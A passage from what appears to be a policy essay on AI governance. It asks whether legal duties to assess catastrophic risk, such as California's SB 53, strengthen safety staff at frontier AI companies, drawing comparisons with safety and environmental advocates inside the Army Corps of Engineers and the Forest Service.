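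Published promises can also give staff little protection. Under OpenAI's safety framework, any employee may report a suspected violation, and employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave the framework only 25 per cent for its speak-up culture, because it guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. SB 53 now provides some of the missing protection for staff in California.

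### Safety staff who share the company's mission

The Corps built dams for decades before it hired many biologists. Frontier AI developers had safety researchers early on, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 largely to put more emphasis on safety. A law requiring these companies to assess catastrophic risks may therefore strengthen a group they already have, without bringing in people with different values.

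The interview studies give this idea some support. Most of the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed had strong computer science backgrounds, like the engineers whose work they questioned. Of the 15 people in Rakova and colleagues' study who held official posts, seven had moved from other jobs in the same organisation and eight had come from outside. The Corps and the Forest Service had to recruit from other professions far more often. But both studies are several years old, and neither was about frontier safety teams. A proper test would need staff figures like those the Forest Service published, covering the periods before and after the laws took effect and showing what safety staff had trained in and where they had worked previously.

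The better evidence is that managers and safety staff at AI companies largely share a fear of disaster, as Coxon, Hubinger and Marks describe it, and that senior people may feel it most. In 1981, by contrast, forest rangers and environmentalists wanted different things from a forest. Marks thought the companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is right, hiring more people who worry about AI would change little, because the companies already employ many of them.

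A legal duty could still help because it would also apply to rivals. A researcher who asks for another month of testing usually hears that a less careful company will use the month to get ahead. That reply is weaker if every large developer has to run the same tests. The July letter asked for something similar on a larger scale, since its signatories worked for competing companies. SB 53 helps only a little because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds.

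When safety staff share the company's mission, colleagues are more likely to invite them to early meetings and understand their warnings, and managers have less reason to treat them as intruders. The danger is that they also share the company's reasons for going ahead. Advocates in the agencies probably adopted their agency's outlook gradually, but a safety researcher may accept before the first day of work that the company has to stay ahead of its rivals. Such a person can be sincere about the risk and still approve a release that someone with no stake in the competition would oppose.

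The examples of Hubinger and Marks show that people who share the mission can still criticise their employer in public. But their criticism was about the whole industry's course, and neither was trying to stop a particular release. If assessment duties mainly strengthen people like them, safety staff should more often get the time, computing power and better tests that nearly everyone at the company says they want. They should make much less progress when they advise letting a competitor release first.
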